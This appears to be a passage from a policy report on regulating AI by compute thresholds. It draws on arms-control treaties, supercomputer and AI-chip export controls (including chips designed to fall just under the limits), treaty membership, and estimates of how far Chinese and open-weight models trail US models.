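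*Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), an American briefing document from the month of the signing, said that MIRVs would increase the warheads on the Minuteman force, which made up nearly all of the land-based missiles, from about 1,100 to about 2,100. The submarine force gained many more. The navy put the new Poseidon missile on 31 submarines with 16 tubes each, and a Poseidon usually carried about ten warheads, for a total of nearly 5,000. Another 160 tubes kept the older Polaris missile, whose warheads all fell on one target and so count as one here.

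| US missiles | Launchers, before and after | Warheads before MIRVs | Warheads after MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | About 1,100 | About 2,100 |
| On submarines | 656 | 656 | About 5,100 |
| Total | 1,710 | About 1,800 | About 7,200 |

The number of separate targets that American missiles could hit therefore rose about fourfold without any additional launchers. The Soviet Union followed within a few years, with larger missiles that could carry more. It eventually deployed 308 heavy SS-18s with up to ten warheads each. These alone could deliver about 3,000 warheads, twice the number of land-based missiles the Soviet Union had at the time of the freeze.

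MIRVs also made a surprise attack more attractive. When each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroys. A missile with ten warheads might destroy several in their silos. By the late 1970s American officials feared that Soviet MIRVs could destroy the Minuteman force this way, so the freeze on launchers had not provided the security against surprise attack that made them worth limiting.

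*SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, says the negotiators left MIRVs out because the opening of the talks was delayed from autumn 1968 to late 1969. During the delay, the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The briefing notes suggest that self-interest mattered too, since they present the freeze as a way to stop a growing Soviet lead in launchers from threatening the American lead in weapons. A party that is ahead in something a treaty doesn't count has a good reason to leave it uncounted, and a country with the best AI training methods might have the same reason to favor a limit that counts only compute.

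SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, put a separate cap on launchers for missiles with MIRVs. START, signed in 1991, was the first treaty to limit total warheads. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, such as three for a Minuteman III and ten for an SS-18. Officials could then multiply the missiles they could see by the number for that type, and inspectors could visit bases to check that no missile carried more.

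The rules for bombers were much looser. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. The first 150 American bombers with such missiles counted as ten warheads each, although they could carry twenty under START, so up to 1,500 weapons could go uncounted. The negotiators partly intended to favour bombers, because they take hours to reach their targets and are less useful for a surprise attack.

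New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the actual number of warheads on each deployed missile. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and check the declared figure. But every deployed heavy bomber counted as a single warhead. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so a count of loaded weapons would have been close to zero, and the negotiators settled on one per bomber as a convention. A B-52 can carry twenty cruise missiles, so fifty B-52s could carry 1,000 but would have counted as 50 warheads.

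New START also left out warheads in storage, which a country could load onto missiles that had room for more. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Counting warheads depended on letting foreign inspectors into missile bases, which neither government would have accepted in 1972.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT and roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They wanted to restrain the development of new, high-yield weapons. The treaty used yield as a proxy for weapons development, and the size of a seismic wave was in turn a proxy for yield.

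van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how the two sides arrived at the number. The director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger then raised the offer because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three, and the main attraction of 150 was probably that it hardly affected the American weapons programme.

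The limit also took effect only in 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test bigger designs. The United States used the time to test warheads of about two to seven times the limit. Afterwards, missiles became more accurate, which reduced the need for large explosions, and designers got better at predicting a high yield from a smaller test. As a result, the 150-kiloton limit became less and less restrictive. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, found that test limits had not prevented new types of warheads and bombs.

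The public dispute was about measurement. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, and seismologists estimate its yield with a formula:

m = a + b log Y

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and log is the logarithm to base 10. Seismologists find the constants a and b by fitting the formula to explosions of known yield. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

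Nevada turned out to be a poor guide to Kazakhstan, where the main Soviet test site was. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy of passing waves. Under the Soviet site the rock is old, cold and solid, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal. The constants that the US government used are classified, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published formulas for hard rock at the two sites:

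Soviet site at Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. The Nevada formula would convert that magnitude to about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

The gap between the two values of a is 0.53, but b differs as well, which offsets part of it at high yields. The Office of Technology Assessment put the overall difference between the sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. If b is 0.75 at both sites and a differs by 0.35, the estimated yield is wrong by a factor of

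10^(0.35/0.75) ≈ 2.9.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the constant becomes a large error in the yield. An error of 0.3 puts the yield off by a factor of 2.5, and an error of 0.4 by a factor of 3.4.

American experts had reason to expect this. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on an island in Alaska, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons. Yet when the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the accusation.

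In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. With only half of the 0.35 corrected, yield estimates would still be about 1.7 times too high, and a legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of 257 kilotons.

Critics thought even this correction too generous. Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adjusted its assumptions to avoid confronting Moscow, and that within a year the Soviets were again testing at roughly twice the limit. But if the Soviets were testing right at the 150-kiloton limit, making only half the necessary correction would have made their tests appear nearly twice as large. The Reagan administration nevertheless accused the Soviet Union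 of "likely" violations.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had central yield estimates above 150 kilotons. About as many American tests did when analysts used the same method, which is what random error should produce if both countries were testing up to the limit. The office also cited estimates averaging 149.7 kilotons for the six largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Those estimates used a correction of 0.35 and, where available, data from surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Gregory van der Vink directed this study and co-wrote the 1993 article, so the two are not independent.

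Random error caused further confusion. American officials said their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, and Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. A cheating government also couldn't know beforehand whether the error would make its test look smaller or larger.

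A few explosions of known yield at the Soviet site would have settled the size of the correction. The original treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. The Senate delayed ratification partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, and this held up the data that might have resolved the doubt. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

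The Reagan administration wanted on-site measurement with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. They estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens, which shows how fast the shock wave is expanding. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried their methods together on one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes in *Joint Verification Experiment*.

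The Nevada result embarrassed Washington because the CORRTEX measurement of the American explosion was 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had estimated it at 140. The US government said the test was legal. On-site measurement also had errors, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic estimates could be just as accurate once the test sites were calibrated.

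On-site measurement was still very useful for calibration. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) reports that on-site measurements, better knowledge of Soviet geology and new analytical methods had all lowered American estimates of past Soviet tests. The committee ruled out any major violation. It could not tell whether the Soviets had complied fully or slightly exceeded the limit a few times, and it saw no clear military reason for small violations.

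New protocols in 1990 gave each side the right to inspect the site of any test above 35 kilotons and to take on-site measurements of any test above 50. These triggers were well below the limit so that a government trying to hide a large test would have to disguise it as a very small one. The Senate approved the treaty that September.

A regulator who infers capability from compute faces a similar calibration problem, and testing models whose training compute is known would help. But the regulator would soon have to replace a curve fitted to this year's AI models, whereas one good calibration is enough for Kazakhstan because the rock there stays the same for millions of years.

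### The Iran nuclear deal

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, first chose a capability to limit and then derived the deal's numerical limits from it. They chose breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. At the start of the talks it was a matter of weeks, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), and the American team had instructions to extend it to a year and keep it there for a decade or more. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* puts the starting figure at two or three months.

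Uranium has to pass through thousands of centrifuges, which gradually raise the share of the isotope that bombs need. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units, or SWU. Leaving aside any partly enriched stock, the breakout time in years is roughly

T = W / (n × s),

where W is the work needed for one bomb, n is the number of centrifuges, and s is the output of each one per year. Starting from natural uranium, W is very roughly 5,000 SWU. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its basic IR-1 centrifuges for ten years, as Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* sets out. The Washington Institute reports that American officials assumed an output of 0.9 to 1.0 SWU per machine, which gives a breakout time of about a year. Iran's own figure of 0.66 gives a year and a half.

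Partly enriched uranium shortens the breakout time because much of the work is already done. The deal therefore also capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kilograms for 15 years. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that this was not nearly enough material for one weapon. Negotiators could trade the limits against each other. For example, Iran could keep a larger stockpile but accept fewer centrifuges, and the breakout time would stay the same.

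The formula works only if inspectors know about all the centrifuges. FPRI (2015), a US foreign policy institute, doubted that the Obama administration was demanding inspections intrusive enough to rule out a hidden stock. Defense One replies that breakout using secret sites alone would take much longer, but this doesn't fully answer the worry that Iran might use secret centrifuges alongside declared ones.

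Better technology would also have weakened the limits. The deal allowed Iran to bring in advanced centrifuges after the early years, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. But the deal broke down for political reasons long before then. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran responded by running more centrifuges and enriching uranium beyond 3.67%.

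Negotiators could derive the limits from breakout time because they knew the physics of enrichment, agreed on roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and were dealing with an old centrifuge, the IR-1, based on a Dutch design that Iran acquired through Pakistan. Washington's and Tehran's estimates of its output differed by a factor of about 1.5, which changed the estimated breakout time by several months.

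For AI, the equivalent of n is the number of chips, which inspectors could in principle count. W has no agreed value, because nobody knows how much compute a given dangerous capability requires. The equivalent of s is how much capability developers get from each operation, which improves every year at a rate researchers can't measure precisely. A negotiator who wanted to guarantee a year's warning could write down the same equation for AI, but would know only n.

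## How have computing limits in export controls aged?

American export controls provide the longest record of regulating by computing performance. They restricted supercomputers in the 1990s and have restricted AI chips since 2022. The limits apply to a machine's speed, so they resemble a cap on FLOP/s more than one on training compute. Unlike the parties to an arms treaty, the US government could change its limits whenever it liked. It did so often, but still struggled to keep up with ordinary computers and with chips that manufacturers designed to fit the rules.

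### Supercomputers and MTOPS

In the 1990s the Commerce Department rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers rated above a set limit to countries such as Russia and China. The rating was a proxy for military usefulness, for example in designing and testing weapons.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them to advances in computing, though it was not a statement of the main panel's views. Officials instead raised the thresholds through separate decisions. The table shows the main increases, using figures from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002). GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for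 Congress.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Until February 1994 | 195 (the definition of a supercomputer) |
| By the end of 1995 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | For China, Russia and similar countries: 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit for a civilian buyer in China rose 27-fold in six years, and nearly sevenfold in the last year and a half of that period, mainly because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) justifies the limit of 28,000 on the grounds that computers up to that level were widely available commercially, which made it a "realistic and enforceable control level".

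Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995) examined where a limit could succeed. According to GAO's 1998 summary, the study found that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost government and industry too much, become increasingly ineffective and damage the credibility of export controls. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, set out three premises that any such control depends on: some important military work needs powerful computers, hostile countries are able to do that work, and the computers have features that make them controllable.

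These premises imply a minimum and a maximum for the threshold. It can't be lower than the performance of machines that anyone can buy, and it shouldn't be higher than the performance that the dangerous work requires. The minimum rises as ordinary computers improve, while the maximum stays the same, or falls if programmers find better methods. Eventually the minimum passes the maximum, and no useful threshold is left. The same could happen to a limit on training compute if training models with dangerous capabilities becomes cheap enough for ordinary companies.

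GAO concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective. The controls applied to individual machines, but engineers had learned to link many cheap computers into a cluster. Clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president had announced that August. One was at a research centre in India, although sales to India above the limit needed a licence. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Governor Newsom used almost the same phrase 24 years later when he vetoed SB 1047.

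Experts at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically. But a determined government could provide the staff to do this work.

GAO also criticised how the White House justified each increase. The law required the president to assess all militarily significant uses of computers at the new level and how those uses would affect national security, but the president's reports mostly discussed which machines were on the market. GAO made similar complaints in *Export Controls* (2001) about the next increase. By then the president's report acknowledged clustering, but it still did not assess the security effects.

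MTOPS itself was out of date because it did not account properly for new processor designs. The US replaced it in April 2006, following an agreement among the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced Adjusted Peak Performance, measured in weighted teraFLOPS. The formula multiplies each processor's peak rate of calculations on 64-bit numbers, in trillions per second, by a weight, then adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a type common in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for others.

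Calculations on 64-bit numbers suit physics simulations, but AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but fewer than 20 trillion on 64-bit ones. The new measure was therefore a poor guide to the chips that would matter most 16 years later.

### The A800, H800 and H20

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met both of two tests. One was a measure that the government later named total processing performance, or TPP:

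TPP = R × b

Here R is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, which corrects for a weakness of plain FLOP totals. The limit was 4,800, and the A100 was just above it at 312 × 16 = 4,992.

The other test was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with other chips, and the limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results, so slow connections leave chips idle.

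Because a chip had to meet both tests to be restricted, Nvidia needed to change only one number. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the A800 and H800 as basically the same chips as the A100 and H100, with slower connections and, in the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic. Chinese developers still got the full 16-bit and 8-bit performance, and engineers could avoid part of the delay from slower connections by having chips calculate while data was in transit.

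In October 2023 the government dropped the interconnect test, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 needed a licence however slow its connections were. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips below 4,800 for a buyer to combine, much as engineers had clustered cheap computers in the 1990s. The strictest category covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. A second category covered chips with either

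- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, so its density is only 2.9. It therefore falls outside both categories. Nvidia's specifications show how each product fitted the rule of its day:

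| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Allowed until the October 2023 rule |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Allowed until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Allowed by the October 2023 rule; licence required from April 2025 |
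| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance but more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. This makes it good at inference, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token it generates. Suppose a model has 40 billion one-byte parameters. An H20 can read all 40 gigabytes 100 times a second, so it can generate up to 100 tokens a second for a single user, compared with about 84 for an H100. Each token takes about 80 billion operations, so the H20 would be using less than 3% of its arithmetic capacity. The advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because each read of the parameters then serves every user and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

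The 2023 rule limited training fairly well but did little to limit inference, which developers were about to rely on much more for reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Washington think tank IFP, warned that Chinese companies were waiting for more than 1.3 million H20 chips worth over $16 billion. The US began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume.

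### The rules in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January. Officials now review applications to export chips to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They previously reviewed these applications with a presumption of denial. The Nvidia H200 qualifies for case-by-case review, although its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 at which the licence requirement begins.

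The rule covers memory bandwidth, which the 2023 tests did not measure. Two of its conditions also make it hard to design a chip to fit the limits. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. A new model made only for China would fail both.

Another gap had existed since 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on November 19. Exporters now need a licence if they know chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant"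 amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the cutoff as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips could perform around 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, which addresses the clustering problem that GAO identified in 2000. A company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected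 data centres, which would be awkward for a large training run but adequate for serving users.

Export controls remain difficult to enforce. Ansari notes that they assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop restricted companies from renting chips or combining weaker ones. The controls provide no means of doing any of this. The November rule makes some rentals illegal, but it mostly relies on exporters and data centres to investigate their own customers.

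### What did DeepSeek show?

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The model's training compute was a third of the EU threshold, but its quality surprised many people, and some concluded that chip controls don't work.

The October 2022 interconnect test failed to stop DeepSeek from training a strong model, V3. But V3 is little evidence of whether the stricter 2023 rule works, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s until that rule took effect. Chips also last for years, so a developer can keep training on old stock long after a government stops new sales. IFP adds that the computer DeepSeek used for V3 probably breached a separate rule on using American chips in large supercomputers. If so, V3 is evidence of weak enforcement as well as a badly chosen metric.

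One successful training run doesn't show that DeepSeek had all the compute it wanted, because a laboratory also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. Scarcity may have pushed DeepSeek towards efficient methods, but nobody can observe what its engineers would have built with ten times as many chips.

### Revising the number

The supercomputer limits would have worked better with a planned schedule. If the limit for civilian buyers in China had doubled every 15 months from January 1996, it would have reached 190,000 MTOPS six years later, as the actual limit did. In August 2000 it would have been about 87,000, above the best known clusters, while the actual limit was 28,000. But nobody in 1996 knew the right rate. A schedule also would not have addressed GAO's main complaint, that officials were following the computer market without asking which military uses each increase would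 permit.

The chip rules had the opposite problem, since officials mostly needed to tighten them. Officials took a year to close the loophole that had allowed sales of the H800. The drafters of an AI treaty could not count on amending it that quickly, so they would have to anticipate more of the ways around it.

The comparison with chips is imperfect because a chip company has a much stronger reason to aim just below the limit than an AI developer facing a disclosure rule does. The chip company earns money by selling the fastest product the rule allows.

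### Did the controls reduce China's supply?

The effect of the controls is hard to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of China's computing performance, and suggests that the controls gave Chinese supercomputer owners more reason to be secretive, especially if they had smuggled chips. But several pieces of evidence suggest the controls had a substantial effect, at least on training.

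The H20 is one example. A buyer who took 1.3 million H20s instead of the same number of H100s would get 85% less processing performance, equivalent by TPP to only about 195,000 H100s, but more memory bandwidth. The controls therefore restricted training heavily but had little or no effect on some kinds of inference.

Smuggling offset part of this. In *No Red Flags*, published by SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At one and a half to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. If most were at least as powerful as the H100, they added several times as much training capacity as the 1.3 million H20s would have. The estimate relies partly on private data, but trade statistics partly support it. China reports importing 75 times more servers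 from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of that gap has legitimate explanations, because China counts goods by where they were made and many of the servers contain no AI chips.

The smuggling also shows that Chinese companies could not buy enough good chips legally. According to Anthropic, China's domestic chips had not filled the gap by 2025. It told the US government that these chips were nominally competitive but hard to produce and needed substantially more power. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and was arguing for tighter controls, so its assessment deserves some caution.

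American controls explain less of China's chip shortage in 2026, because Beijing has restricted imports too. In July a US official said that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deliveries to the mainland began in August under Chinese import licences. Each buyer was allowed up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, without saying why.

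The November rule seems to be reducing supply outside China as well. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Companies would be unlikely to give up that much business if they expected the rule to be easy to evade.

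## When does it mislead to key obligations to who has joined?

Export controls can restrict a Chinese company without China's consent because they bind the seller, but a treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Treaty membership, like a compute total, is an easily checked proxy. It shows which states have promised to limit a dangerous capability, but negotiators worry about who has that capability.

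Membership works well enough as a proxy while outsiders lack the capability and cannot get it quickly. It misleads when a capable state stays out, a party leaves, or the capability spreads from parties to others through theft, trade or publication. All of these have happened with weapons. AI capability spreads more easily because a trained model is a file that people can copy.

### Staying out, leaving and leaking

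The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other party has to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The cutoff fit the world of 1968, but it doesn't reflect later changes. India tested a device in 1974, Pakistan followed in 1998, and most experts believe Israel has had weapons since the late 1960s. None of the three has joined, and they could join only by disarming, as South Africa did before it joined in 1991. India therefore can't join as a nuclear-weapon state, although public estimates suggest its arsenal is not much smaller than Britain's.

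North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and completed its plutonium-producing reactor while it was a member. The treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

None of this makes the treaty a failure. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American alliances are probably part of the reason.

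Japan left the naval treaties more openly. It wanted equality with the United States and Britain instead of a smaller tonnage quota, and in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. In 1937 it began building the Yamato, a battleship far above the old limits that entered service four years later. The other powers had time to respond. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty with "escalator" clauses, which let them raise their own limits if a country outside the treaty rejected those limits or built bigger ships. They soon used the clauses for both guns and tonnage. The clauses kept the parties from falling behind, but this meant that their limits depended on what the outsider did.

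A notice period helps only if it is longer than the time a departing state needs to build what the treaty forbids. Japan needed about four years to build a battleship, but DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months. A state that gave three months' notice, as the NPT requires, might finish a forbidden model before the notice expired.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how membership can become misleading over time. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. China was not a party, which hardly mattered in 1987 because the negotiators were worried about Europe. China then built a large force of such missiles. In 2017 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.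 The United States withdrew in 2019, formally because Russia had deployed a forbidden missile, but American officials also complained about China.

Capability can also spread while the list of parties stays the same. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor and took uranium centrifuge designs home. Pakistan used them for its bomb, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Article III of the NPT bars parties from supplying nuclear material or equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can monitor the material, a rule that works for uranium shipments but not for stolen blueprints.

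### Why did every state join the Montreal Protocol?

The Montreal Protocol, also from 1987, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. A country that stayed out could have taken over the production the parties gave up. To prevent this, in 1990 the parties banned imports of CFCs from non-parties, and in 1993, after an amendment, they banned exports to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs. A country that exported refrigerators therefore risked losing most of its customers by staying out.

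The rules made an exception for a non-party that could show it was obeying the limits. Parties could trade with it as if it had joined, so access to the market depended on what a country did with CFCs.

Every member of the United Nations has since joined. It is hard to say how much of this the trade rules achieved, because developing countries also got an extra ten years to comply and money to pay for it, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. China and India joined only after the parties had agreed to create a fund. A trade ban on refrigerators is also much easier to enforce than one on software, because customs officers can inspect a refrigerator.

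### How far behind are the likely outsiders in AI?

An agreement limited to the United States and its allies would cover the American companies that lead in AI but leave out China, the closest competitor. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag of each major open-weight release by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's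 Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the flagship models that Raschka lists were two to six months behind at launch. Laboratories may have had private models at these levels earlier, so the true lag is probably longer.

Other estimates based largely on public tests are similar. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in an earlier estimate of its own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

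The lag looks longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model was about two months behind the leaders on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, and about eight months behind on the tests CAISI selected. It scored 97% on one mathematics competition, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, also found a longer lag on private tests, at eight to ten months compared with four to six on public ones. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the comparison, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. The longer figures are probably the better guide to what the models can do.

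A treaty might concern one dangerous skill, and the lag varies by skill. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on tests of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, did much better, matching Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July, the institute had estimated the gap in such skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and it thinks the gap has broadly held since.

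A compute ceiling might not have restrained these models even if China had joined. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. The model scored 148 on Epoch's capability index in January 2026, five months after GPT-5 scored 150 with roughly eleven times as much compute. Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

American companies already depend on Chinese models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. It adds that most American AI start-ups seem to use Chinese weights somewhere in their products. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers relying on Chinese models too.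 Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, trained its Inkling model partly on text generated by the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. If the United States joined a treaty and China did not, Chinese models would still be widely used in the United States.

### What happens if the leaders freeze?

Suppose the parties to a treaty stop improving their models, and an outsider is six months behind. If the outsider keeps its pace, it catches up in six months and then moves ahead. But if some of its progress came from copying the parties' models and methods, it will slow down as it runs out of things to copy.

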